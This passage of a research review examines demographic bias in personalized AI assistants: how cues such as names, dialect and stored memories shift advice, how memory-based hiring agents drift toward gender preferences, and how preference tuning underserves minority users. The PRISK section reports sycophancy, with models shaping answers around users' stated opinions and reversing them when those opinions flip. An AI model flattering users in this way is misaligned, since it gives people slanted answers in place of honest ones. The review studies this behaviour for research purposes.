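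These improvements may not have come from learning to disregard profiles. Every preferred answer was correct and every rejected one was wrong, so the training also rewarded accuracy in general. Both models gained about 7 points on a general knowledge test, which is consistent with a general improvement in accuracy. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could still use a profile when it mattered. A model that has learned to call personal details irrelevant might also call a patient's sex irrelevant in the heart attack example.

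### The same group with different cues

All these experiments use a cue to stand for a group. If cues are interchangeable, a model should respond the same way to a Black user whether the cue is a name, a dialect, a past conversation or a plain statement. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They expanded 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, salaries and law into 14,440, and asked each with different cues to race and gender in an American setting.

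The names came from three separate lists of 200 names each. The past conversations came from two collections of real chats. The explicit cue was a stored memory such as "User is a Black male". For dialect, a model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that some Black Americans speak, and a native speaker checked the translations.

For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with its answer when there was no cue. Suppose a name makes the model 10 points more likely to recommend a doctor for a headache, 5 points less likely for a rash, and has no effect for a cough. If a dialect changes those three answers in much the same way, the correlation between the two cues' effects is close to 1. If it changes different answers, the correlation is lower.

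| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different cue types | 0.66 |
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, two collections of past chats | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, past chats and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The pattern of answers therefore depended much more on the type of cue than on the group it suggested. Calling a user Tyrone had almost the same effect as calling him Brian, but a noticeably different effect from describing him as Black.

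A gap can exist even when the correlation is 0.98. If a model gave Black users exactly $3,000 less than White users on every salary question, the correlation would be perfect, because it measures whether the two sets of answers rise and fall together, not whether their averages match. Noise probably explains some of the low correlation for dialect. The result for names averages over 100 names per race for each question, while the result for dialect comes from a single rewording that each model answered at most three times. Noise is less likely to explain the correlation of 0.84 between names and explicit labels, since both had many versions.

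Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and White users in each of the nine combinations of model and topic. The averages were usually close to equal when names or past chats signalled race, but often differed when dialect or explicit labels did. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine. For example, when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made it more favourable to Black users and others less.

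They also found that a researcher who used only one cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of a gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. But the majority isn't necessarily right, and past chats, the most realistic cue, disagreed with it in five of the nine combinations for race. Average gaps with past chats were also small, so some of these disagreements probably concern differences too slight to matter.

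Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from six cues and a largely different set of seven models. Explicit statements by the user produced significant differences far more often than names or real past conversations did. Which differences appeared also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced differences in nine cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. On two of the tasks, Black and White users ranked in the opposite order when the cue was an explicit statement rather than a real conversation.

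Weeber and colleagues also report correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, far above the 0.66 in Tonneau and colleagues. The two results need not contradict each other, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, without subtracting the answer the model gives when it has no cue. Any model will recommend a doctor more often for chest pain than for a mild cold, whatever it knows about the user, and this alone makes the answers under two cues look alike. Salary answers correlated above 0.98, presumably because the job mostly determines the figure. Subtracting the uncued answer removes the part that comes from the question and leaves the effect of the cue, which is what matters for studying bias.

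The clearest sign of instability is the contrast between two studies that used the same questions about health and pay. Kearney and colleagues used real conversations as the cue and found that older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor and were given lower salary figures. Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age explicitly and found the opposite, with older users over 10 percentage points more likely to be told to see a doctor and given salary figures up to $5,000 higher. The statement "I am 62" may lead a model to associate the user with long experience and poorer health, which a past conversation with a 62-year-old doesn't necessarily do. The models differed between the studies, but someone who read only one would come away with a confident and possibly backwards idea of how assistants treat older people.

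Both studies did find that non-binary users got more liberal answers to political questions. But the studies share questions and some conversations, so this is weaker confirmation than two independent experiments would provide.

### Why cues disagree

One reason is that models often don't connect a cue with the group it is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to guess the user's race. When the memory identified the user as Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. The figure was 9.7% with dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% with names, depending on the list, and about 0.2% with past chats. A model's guess may not match what influences its advice, but the differences between cues are very large.

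If a model gives the same advice to users named Tyrone and Brian, it may treat Black and White users equally, or it may not have inferred race from the names. The same model could behave differently once its memory explicitly states the user's race.

Cues about who the user is also carry other information. Names suggest social class as well as race. Past conversations make the input longer and introduce topics. A separate 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which Tonneau and colleagues discuss, found that topic was an important predictor of the advice that followed. Dialect changes the wording of the question. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers showed larger dialect gaps than those of the other two models. Its outcomes for dialect speakers ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for standard English, depending on the topic. The wording seems to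 have affected the advice without any detectable inference about race.

People who speak the dialect get different advice whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the advice differs because the model handles some sentence structures differently, training it to ignore race would do little, and training it on more text in the dialect might work better.

People who mention their age or race in a message usually do so because they think it matters, so a model may treat the statement as a request for a tailored answer. Weeber and colleagues suggest that statements in the user's own message have a strong effect partly for this reason and partly because the message comes after the system prompt. If they are right, an experiment that inserts "I am Hispanic" before an unrelated question measures the model's reaction to an odd remark as well as to the group. The same words are less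 odd in a stored memory, because assistants do keep such notes.

It is therefore hard to make these experiments both realistic and well controlled. An explicit label changes almost nothing except the group, but few people state their race before asking about overtime pay. Real conversations are what an assistant receives in normal use, but one person's conversation differs from another's in dozens of ways. The answer formats are also artificial. Kearney and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues allowed only a yes, a no or a number, so their results don't cover tone, warnings or follow-up questions. Weeber and colleagues included one free-form writing task, which was one of the two tasks with the fewest differences, but one small task isn't enough to establish whether free text is less affected.

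### What one cue can support

A test that uses a single cue supports claims only about that cue. Poole-Dayan and colleagues showed that three models from 2024 did worse when a question followed a biography of a poorly educated foreigner. This doesn't show that those models did worse for poorly educated foreigners in general, most of whom would never have opened with a biography. Likewise, the lower salary figures that Sorokovikova and colleagues found for women show only what happened after the words "I am a female". An assistant that knows only Emma's name might give her the same figure as Jack, but it might give her a different one if it has read her past chats.

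To estimate the gap for a whole group, a researcher would need to know how often its members give each cue. Suppose that 5% of women tell an assistant their sex and get salary figures that are $2,000 too low, while the other 95% reveal it only through their chats and get figures $100 too high. The average gap is

0.05 × (−$2,000) + 0.95 × $100 = −$5.

An experiment that used explicit statements of sex would find a serious bias against women, while one that used past chats would find a slight bias in their favour. Each result would be accurate for the cue tested but wrong for women as a whole. The near-zero average of the two would hide the substantial loss to women who stated their sex. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately.

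They also recommend checking a cue before relying on it, by measuring how strongly the model associates it with the group and what else the cue changes. A researcher studying dialect, for instance, could compare the questions translated into that dialect with standard English questions at the same reading level. If the gap disappears, sentence complexity is a better explanation than race.

A test with one cue is still enough for some decisions. If a company wants to know whether storing users' first names affects the advice they get, it should change only the names, much as OpenAI did in its study of ChatGPT. If the advice differs significantly, the company has a reason to keep names out of the input for salary questions. If it doesn't, names are probably safe to store, but the company would need to run the test again with whatever else the memory holds about a user, such as their age, children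 or writing style.

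## Simulations of assistants whose memory builds up over time

The experiments above gave a model a fixed description of a user, such as the remembered profiles in Fang and colleagues' test of emotional understanding, and recorded its next answer. An assistant in everyday use keeps adding to its memory, so its advice in June may depend on a guess it stored in January. Following real users for months is slow and intrusive, so several research groups have simulated parts of the process instead.

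### How a difference can enter a memory

After a conversation, a memory system stores the exchange or a model's summary of it. When the user makes another request, the system retrieves the stored items that seem most relevant, often by converting each text into a list of numbers and choosing the items whose numbers are closest to those of the request. The model then acts on these items, and the system may store the result too.

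A group difference can enter at any of these steps. Suppose Emma asks about part-time work for her sister. The assistant may record in memory that Emma herself wants part-time work, a mistake it might be less likely to make with Jack. When she later asks how to get promoted, the system may retrieve that note because both requests concern careers. The model may then use it to suggest roles with shorter hours. If she politely asks about one of them, the assistant can store her question as further evidence that she seems to want part-time work.

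The cycle can also create a difference between groups by chance, so removing every existing prejudice from a model would not prevent it. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this in a hiring task, which Flanagan (2026) describes in *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*. A language model fills twenty jobs in a fictional city with candidates from four invented ethnic groups, all equally likely to succeed. One Aima candidate happens to fail as a doctor, and the model starts steering other Aima candidates towards lower-status work. Once it stops trying them as doctors, it gets no results that could correct this. The models' allocations were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse.

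### A recruiter's assistant

LinkedIn already has a hiring assistant with memory. Company engineer Praveen Bodigutla told Stack Overflow (2026) that LinkedIn built the memory system because recruiters express hiring preferences while they work with the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the system stores past exchanges, facts about users and their preferences, and procedures in separate layers.

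Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated a simpler agent of this kind. They invented 1,000 recruiters and divided 10,000 job postings among them. For each posting, they drew four to ten biographies of people in the right profession and had the recruiter shortlist one. The chance of choosing a man or a woman followed the profession's gender mix, and the choice also depended on how well the biography matched the profession. These choices became the recruiter's memory.

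In its most personalized form, the agent summarized this memory, rewrote the recruiter's request to fit it, and expanded the request into a job description. It then retrieved the 20 biographies closest to the description and re-ranked them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it did the writing and re-ranking.

Recruiters look mostly at the top of a list, so Gharat and colleagues weighted each place:

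attention at place r = [1 / log₂(r + 1)] / 7.04.

Dividing the bracketed term by 7.04, its sum over all 20 places, makes the shares add up to 1. First place gets 14.2% of the attention, second place 9.0% and last place 3.2%. If ten men held the top ten places and ten women the bottom ten, the men would get 65% of the attention.

The table shows men's share of attention, in percent, before and after re-ranking, separately for recruiters whose remembered choices were men and those whose remembered choices were women.

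| Version of the agent | Past choices men | Past choices women |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized re-ranking only | 83 → 84 | 61 → 51 |
| The same, but always retrieving ten men and ten women | 53 → 58 | 52 → 40 |
| All steps personalized, gender withheld from the rewritten request | 61 → 68 | 37 → 30 |
| All steps personalized, gender included | 61 → 69 | 26 → 21 |
| Gender withheld and explicit gender words removed from biographies | 55 → 56 | 39 → 40 |

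The two columns differ even before any personalization, at 83% and 61% in the first row, probably because recruiters who had chosen men were more often hiring in mostly male professions. The second row is the clearest test, since both kinds of recruiter started with almost equal attention to men and women. Re-ranking then moved the lists in opposite directions, each towards the recruiter's past choices. With ten men and ten women on a list, men's share of attention can't fall below about 35%, so a share of 40% means women held most of the top places.

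None of these recruiters had stated a preference about gender. Yet 60.5% of the agent's rewritten instructions mentioned a gender preference, and GPT-4.1 classified 73% of the memory summaries as favouring or disfavouring candidates of one gender. The agent had apparently treated the gender balance of a profession as the recruiter's own preference. For example, a recruiter who hires nurses will mostly hire women because most nurses are women, but may have no objection to hiring a man.

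Personalization also helped the agent serve recruiters better by the study's measure, which was how closely the biographies of the top five candidates resembled those of the recruiter's past choices. Similarity was 0.41 without personalization, 0.50 with personalized retrieval and 0.52 after re-ranking, so most of the gain came from retrieval. In the version that included gender, re-ranking also widened the difference in men's share between the two kinds of recruiter from 35 points to 48. A developer could plausibly leave re-ranking out and lose little. Part of the gain in similarity may itself be bias, because biographies contain gendered words and men's biographies will tend to resemble each other.

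The recruiter is the user here, and the candidates are third parties. If Emma applies to a recruiter who has mostly shortlisted men, she may be ranked lower on a list she never sees, while the recruiter gets candidates who look familiar and has no reason to complain. Comparing the service that male and female recruiters receive would not reveal her loss. An average over all recruiters might not reveal it either, since some lists moved towards men and others towards women. Those who lose out are likely to be people who are unusual in their profession, such as women in engineering and men in nursing. Candidates also compete for places, so ranking one lower ranks another higher, and the objection to levelling down is weak.

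With explicit gender words removed, re-ranking barely changed the average shares. To check for remaining bias, Gharat and colleagues took candidates of the gender the recruiter had not favoured and counted how many less relevant candidates of the other gender ranked above them. Re-ranking increased this count in 77% of cases with full personalization and in 57% after the words were removed. The removal had missed terms such as "actress" and "husband".

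The 57% is hard to interpret, though, because relevance meant only the similarity between a biography and the profession. A re-ranking that properly considered something else, such as experience, would also lift some "less relevant" people. The evidence that cleaning the text helps is stronger than the evidence about how much bias remains afterward. *Memories That Discriminate*, another study of a hiring agent, likewise traces bias to how the agent interprets its memory, even when the memory contains no openly stereotyped phrase. It proposes adding fairness instructions suited to the task while the agent is working.

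Gharat and colleagues ran each search once, and the agent never stored its own list or the recruiter's response to it. They therefore observed bias growing from one step of a search to the next, but did not test whether it grows over months.

### Prejudiced remarks over a hundred turns

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected six models to three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and simulated 100 turns with each combination. At every turn the user asked an academic exam question, and the system stored the question and answer.

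In some turns, another model added a prejudiced remark to the question. The user might complain about an older colleague who couldn't learn a new program, express patronizing concern for a group, or treat a stereotype as a statistical fact. The question itself stayed the same and still had a correct answer. Such remarks appeared in 0% or about 10%, 20% or 30% of turns, depending on the run.

Every 20 turns, the researchers paused to test the model on decisions about other people, such as where a worker's salary should fall on a scale from 0 to 100. The test has 3,776 scenarios covering nine kinds of bias, and within each comparison only the person's group changes. The model could read its memory during the test but not add to it. The measure of bias was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores,

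bias = √[ (1/K) × Σ (score of group k − mean score)² ],

where K is the number of groups. Before any conversation, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average salary scores of 56 to Asian workers, 51 to White workers, 42 to Hispanic workers and 39 to Black workers. That is a bias of about 6.9. Equal scores would give zero.

Bias grew considerably in the large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. It stayed nearly flat in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, even with many prejudiced remarks. It also changed little in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the model is less able to pick up cues from its context.

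Prejudice also spread from one kind of bias to others. When all the remarks concerned one kind, the models became more biased in 70% of the comparisons on other kinds. Random drift alone would produce an increase in about half of the comparisons, so the spread is real but far from universal. Remarks about poor people being unreliable, for example, often went with harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases, perhaps because they made the model concentrate on speed and efficiency.

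Ma and colleagues tested two remedies in simulations where about 30% of turns contained remarks. One was a fixed instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history. With LangMem, the only system with clear results, the instruction reduced the growth in bias by 4% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% in Claude 3 Haiku. It sometimes made the model overcompensate in favour of marginalized groups, which this measure also counts as bias.

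The other remedy was to tag memories. A separate model with no memory of its own inspects each memory and, if it finds prejudice, attaches a label that names the type of bias and explains how to correct for it. The main model can then treat the remark as the user's opinion. The table shows how much bias grew by turn 80, averaged over the nine kinds of bias, with Llama 3.2 3B or DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector.

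| Model and memory system | No remedy | Llama inspects | DeepSeek inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With the stronger inspector, tagging cut the growth in bias by more than half with Mem0 and LangMem, and by 43% and 48% with Letta, but bias still grew in every case. The weaker inspector helped little and sometimes made bias worse. Changing the memory system could matter as much as tagging, since DeepSeek-V3.1 ended up less biased with Letta and no remedy than with Mem0 and the best remedy.

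Ma and colleagues describe tagging memories before storage, but in their detailed account the inspector checks memories after retrieval. The timing matters in a case like the recruiter's because individual records of shortlisting a particular man contain no prejudice to flag. The bias first becomes visible when a model summarizes them as "prefers men". Checking summaries as the agent writes them therefore looks more promising there than checking individual records, although Gharat and colleagues did not measure how reliably a model can spot slanted summaries.

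### Costs that fall on users in general

In both of these simulations, the people at risk were third parties, but memory can also make answers worse for users themselves, whatever their group. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with an evaluation called PRISK, giving each model a user profile, some retrieved memories, both, or neither. The table shows average scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

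| Measure | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

These scores are averages over many users, so they do not measure gaps between groups. They could fall just as far if answers got worse by the same amount for everyone.

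The first measure covers answers like one Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to a former police officer who asked how two economic statistics differ. The model explained them correctly, then compared them to crime figures because of the user's old job. Such remarks are mostly a nuisance. Scores vary widely between models. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

Sycophancy is more serious. When a user who disliked the philosopher Hegel asked for an assessment of him, GPT-5.4 organized its answer around that dislike. When the researchers reversed users' stated preferences, 94.8% of the responses reversed too. In a sample of questions that had produced sycophantic answers, 58% produced them for at least three-quarters of the invented users, and 5.5% for a quarter or fewer. This suggests that sycophancy is a general tendency more than a reaction to particular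 kinds of people.

When the model had both kinds of context, raters' average score for usefulness, out of 5, fell only from 3.9 to 3.8 on the sycophancy questions and rose from 3.1 to 3.6 on the questions about irrelevant details. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore miss most of what PRISK detects. Asking models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary mainly reduced irrelevant details, a fault that users can see. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving them out from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options only from 30.6 to 38.9.

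One small part of PRISK does compare groups. The researchers asked models about common ways to earn extra income and checked which of 42 options the models left out for different invented users. The models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital tasks, women towards crafts and freelance photography, and people in poor health away from consulting. But this comes from a single question, and with 42 options tested at the 5% level, about two per trait could look significant by chance.

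RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tests whether a model can judge when a memory should affect its answer. In its main example, a user who likes strong rhythms asks for audio to help them sleep, and a model that applies the preference recommends fast music. When several memories were present, people correctly judged the relevance of all of them in 73% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the four models. Like PRISK's main scores, these results do not compare demographic groups.

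Telling a model to judge whether each memory applies can make its decisions worse. On past failures from a commercial assistant, this instruction cut the share of fully correct decisions from 48% to 13%. The share rose to 73% with a method that compared the user's request with what they would probably have said if they had wanted the memory used.

Larger models are not reliably better or worse at ignoring irrelevant information about users. RPEval concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four models it tested did worst. PRISK found that larger models in the Qwen3 family mentioned fewer irrelevant details.

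The way a system stores information may increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* found that three memory systems produced two to four times as much sycophancy on science questions as giving the model the chat history directly. A short note might keep a user's opinion but leave out the doubts the user expressed about it.

These problems could still affect some groups more than others. A profile that mentions depression and debt gives a model more to bring up unprompted than one that mentions a steady job and good health. In one PRISK example, a student asked what a balance sheet shows and was advised to consider counselling. To find out whether disadvantaged users get more responses like this, researchers would have to score answers to the same questions separately for each group.

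### When a program plays the user

The size of these effects depends heavily on what the researchers put into the memories. PRISK is a stress test, because its memories were related to the question but deliberately unhelpful. Ma and colleagues planted remarks that closely matched their test. For example, the remarks blamed poor people's mistakes on a lack of self-discipline, and the test question was how far to trust people on low incomes with credit. Few real users are likely to make a prejudiced remark in three of every ten requests, and those who do may also correct the assistant, change the subject or delete a memory. Only audits of real accounts can establish what assistants' memories of their users contain.

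Simulated users can also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with language models playing the customer. Both asked a customer-service agent to do the same tasks, such as returning an order. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. On tasks where the simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, Americans succeeded 39%.

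The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because the two groups differed in both. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

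The simulation also predicted success rates less accurately for the group that got worse service. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute difference between the simulated and real success rates across the levels. This average error was 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of the dialect. The researchers compared both groups with the same simulated customers, so a developer who tested the agent only on those customers would have found no gap between the groups.

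## Training on individual preferences and users with rare tastes

The simulations above changed what an assistant remembered but not the model's weights. Preference tuning changes the weights, so it can disadvantage people before the assistant has stored anything about them. Users with rare preferences are most at risk, such as those who want a blunt two-line answer when most others want a long, friendly one.

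### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model scores answers, and it learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of them. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%. Training then adjusts the model to make the Bradley-Terry loss as small as possible:

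loss = −average of log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer).

The penalty is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it does the opposite. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if the rejected answer does.

### Why a shared model learns the majority's taste

Suppose 100 users compare the same long answer and short answer. Ninety choose the long one and ten choose the short one. A shared reward model has one score for each answer, so all it can adjust is the long answer's lead, d. The average loss is

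−0.9 × log σ(d) − 0.1 × log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, or d ≈ 2.2. The model has correctly learned that 90% of people prefer the long answer. But it now ranks the long answer first for everyone, which is right for all 90 majority users and wrong for all ten of the others.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on pooled preferences learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size, and that its minimum mismatch with a group grows as that group gets smaller or its tastes more distinctive. The paper also reports tests of reward models trained on choices by two groups of users, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than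 chance. Even at two to one, accuracy for the minority was only 48.8%.

The next stage of training can turn a majority into near unanimity. Developers usually reward the assistant for high-scoring answers and penalize it for moving far from the original model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share p of people prefer an answer to the alternative, the ideal result of this training is

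new probability of the answer ∝ original probability × p^(1/β).

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power. If both answers were equally likely at first, the long one becomes 9¹⁰ times as likely as the short one, so the short answer appears about once in 3.5 billion replies. Actual training may stop well short of this theoretical result.

Slocum and colleagues propose controlling variety separately from closeness to the original model, so that an assistant could give the two answers in a 90:10 ratio. That makes sense for a question about politics, where an assistant should reflect a range of views. It doesn't help much with personal taste, because the assistant would choose each user's answer at random. Majority users would get what they want 90% of the time and minority users 10% of the time, so the overall success rate would be 82%, down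 from 90% if the assistant always gave the majority answer. Some disagreement between raters is also random error, which favouring the majority helps to filter out. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random.

### Telling the reward model who is choosing

A personalized reward model scores an answer for a particular user. It can take some of the user's past choices as input along with the request. It can also learn a user code, a short list of numbers that training adjusts until the scores fit that person's choices. Many methods multiply the user's numbers by numbers that describe the answer and add up the results, as the film recommenders described earlier do. The loss is the same as before, but the long answer can now score higher for one user and lower for another, which in principle solves the problem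 of the 90 and the ten.

In practice, it often doesn't. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared three personalized methods with a plain baseline on two datasets of simulated users. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the user code. P-RLHF learns a code for each user and adds it to the model's input, while VPL and GPO use a separate network to work out a representation of the user. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model picked the answer the user preferred.

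| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |

On Personal-LLM, the gap between majority and minority users was 31 points with the baseline, 19 with P-RLHF, 36 with VPL and 55 with GPO. Personalization can therefore help minority users a great deal or leave them worse off, depending on the method.

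Zhao and colleagues describe the baseline as standard reward modelling and list it separately from the personalized methods, but they don't state whether it saw users' past choices. If it did, both methods used personal information, and VPL's lower score can't be attributed to personalization itself. The DSP result suggests that the baseline learned roughly one ranking for everyone. In that dataset, 60% of users prefer an academic writing style, 25% prefer a business style, and three rarer styles are preferred by 5% each. Each test compares the user's preferred style with one of the other four, chosen at random. For users who prefer a rare style, a model that always ranked the two common styles above the three rare ones would be right about 25% of the time, and the baseline was right 31% of the time. VPL and GPO did about as badly, so they barely personalized for these users on DSP.

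The Personal-LLM figures come from 100 simulated users, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Each user's taste is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, with nearly all the weight on one of the ten. Zhao and colleagues measure how common a taste is by its support rate, the average share of other users who would make the same choices. The 15 users with the lowest rates form the minority. They have 300 test pairs in total, so VPL's drop from 56.67% to 50.33% amounts to 19 pairs and could be partly chance. GPO's drop of 68 pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

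Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which still averages over all users. Each user supplies the same number of choices, but majority users' choices reinforce one another, so the model lowers its average loss fastest by learning what those users have in common. One DSP user who preferred literary writing wanted job-hunting tips written in verse. P-RLHF scored the poem 3.77 points below a plain answer, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 2% chance that this user would choose the poem.

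### Specialists distilled into one model

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, also called PAFO, with three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's choices. Because majority users dominate the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on a minority group's choices alone, to produce a specialist for that group.
3. Train a single final model, the student, to reproduce the specialists' judgments. For each pair of answers, the student learns from the specialist for that user's group.

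The last step is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. The student starts as a copy of a minority specialist and minimizes

α × Bradley-Terry loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss,

where the distillation loss measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the specialist's, and α sets the balance. The student sees the user's code and past choices but not the user's group, so the developer needs group labels only during training.

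The aim is a Pareto improvement, meaning that no group does worse than under an existing model and at least one does better:

U_new(g) ≥ U_old(g) for every group g, and U_new(g) > U_old(g) for at least one,

where U(g) is how well the model fits group g's choices. This rules out levelling down. It resembles the first of Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions for fair use, except that the model to beat can itself be personalized.

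| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF, which it builds on, for both groups on both datasets. It raised minority accuracy over the plain baseline by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP. On DSP, the majority's score was 0.04 points below the baseline's 78.76, so PAFO missed its own criterion there, though by too little for any user to notice. For the user who wanted verse, PAFO scored the poem 0.66 points above the plain answer.

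On Personal-LLM, a much simpler method scored 73.33%, only five test pairs short of PAFO. It gives minority users' choices more weight in training, at most 1.3 times the normal amount. The case for PAFO is stronger on DSP, where the extra weight lowered majority users' scores by two points.

On DSP, the majority and minority scores also average over several tastes. The majority score combines the academic and business styles, so users who prefer the business style could have lost accuracy while the combined score held steady. The tests used new pairs of answers but the same people as the training, so they don't show how well PAFO serves new users. The minority specialist scored 86.67% on Personal-LLM, which shows that PAFO recovers only part of what a dedicated model could offer. The gap between majority and minority users was still 16 points on that dataset and 4 on DSP.

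### Protecting the worst-off group

Two methods from 2024 pursue a different goal, which is to make the worst-served group's result as good as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues train a reward model for each group, then look for the assistant π that achieves

max over π of min over groups u of [average score from u's reward model − β × distance of π from the original model].

This method gives each possible assistant the score of its least satisfied group, and training looks for the assistant with the highest score. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users of two kinds, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

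Chakraborty and colleagues tested the objective by having GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write film reviews for a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on pooled choices produced positive but wordy reviews, while training for the worst-off group produced reviews that were both positive and short.

That result depends on the two tastes being compatible. If 90 users want only long answers and 10 want only short ones, then under the objective the assistant would give each kind half the time, if we leave aside the penalty for moving away from the original model. Satisfaction would rise from 0% to 50% among the 10 but fall from 100% to 50% among the 90, lowering the overall average from 90% to 50%. Someone could defend that trade if everyone had to share one answer, but an assistant can answer each user separately.

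Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid some of this conflict by including the user's group in the prompt, so that the same model can answer each group differently. Their objective is

min over π of max over groups g of L(π, g),

where L(π, g) is the loss on group g's choices. The method has no separate reward model. In the Bradley-Terry loss, it replaces an answer's score with β × log(π's probability of the answer / the original model's probability). During training, each group has a weight. The algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses, updates the model on the weighted loss, and repeats.

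Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of this method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's Gemma 2B. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the loss for the worst-served country, raised that country's accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, so they offer a setting that balances worst-case and average performance. The method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

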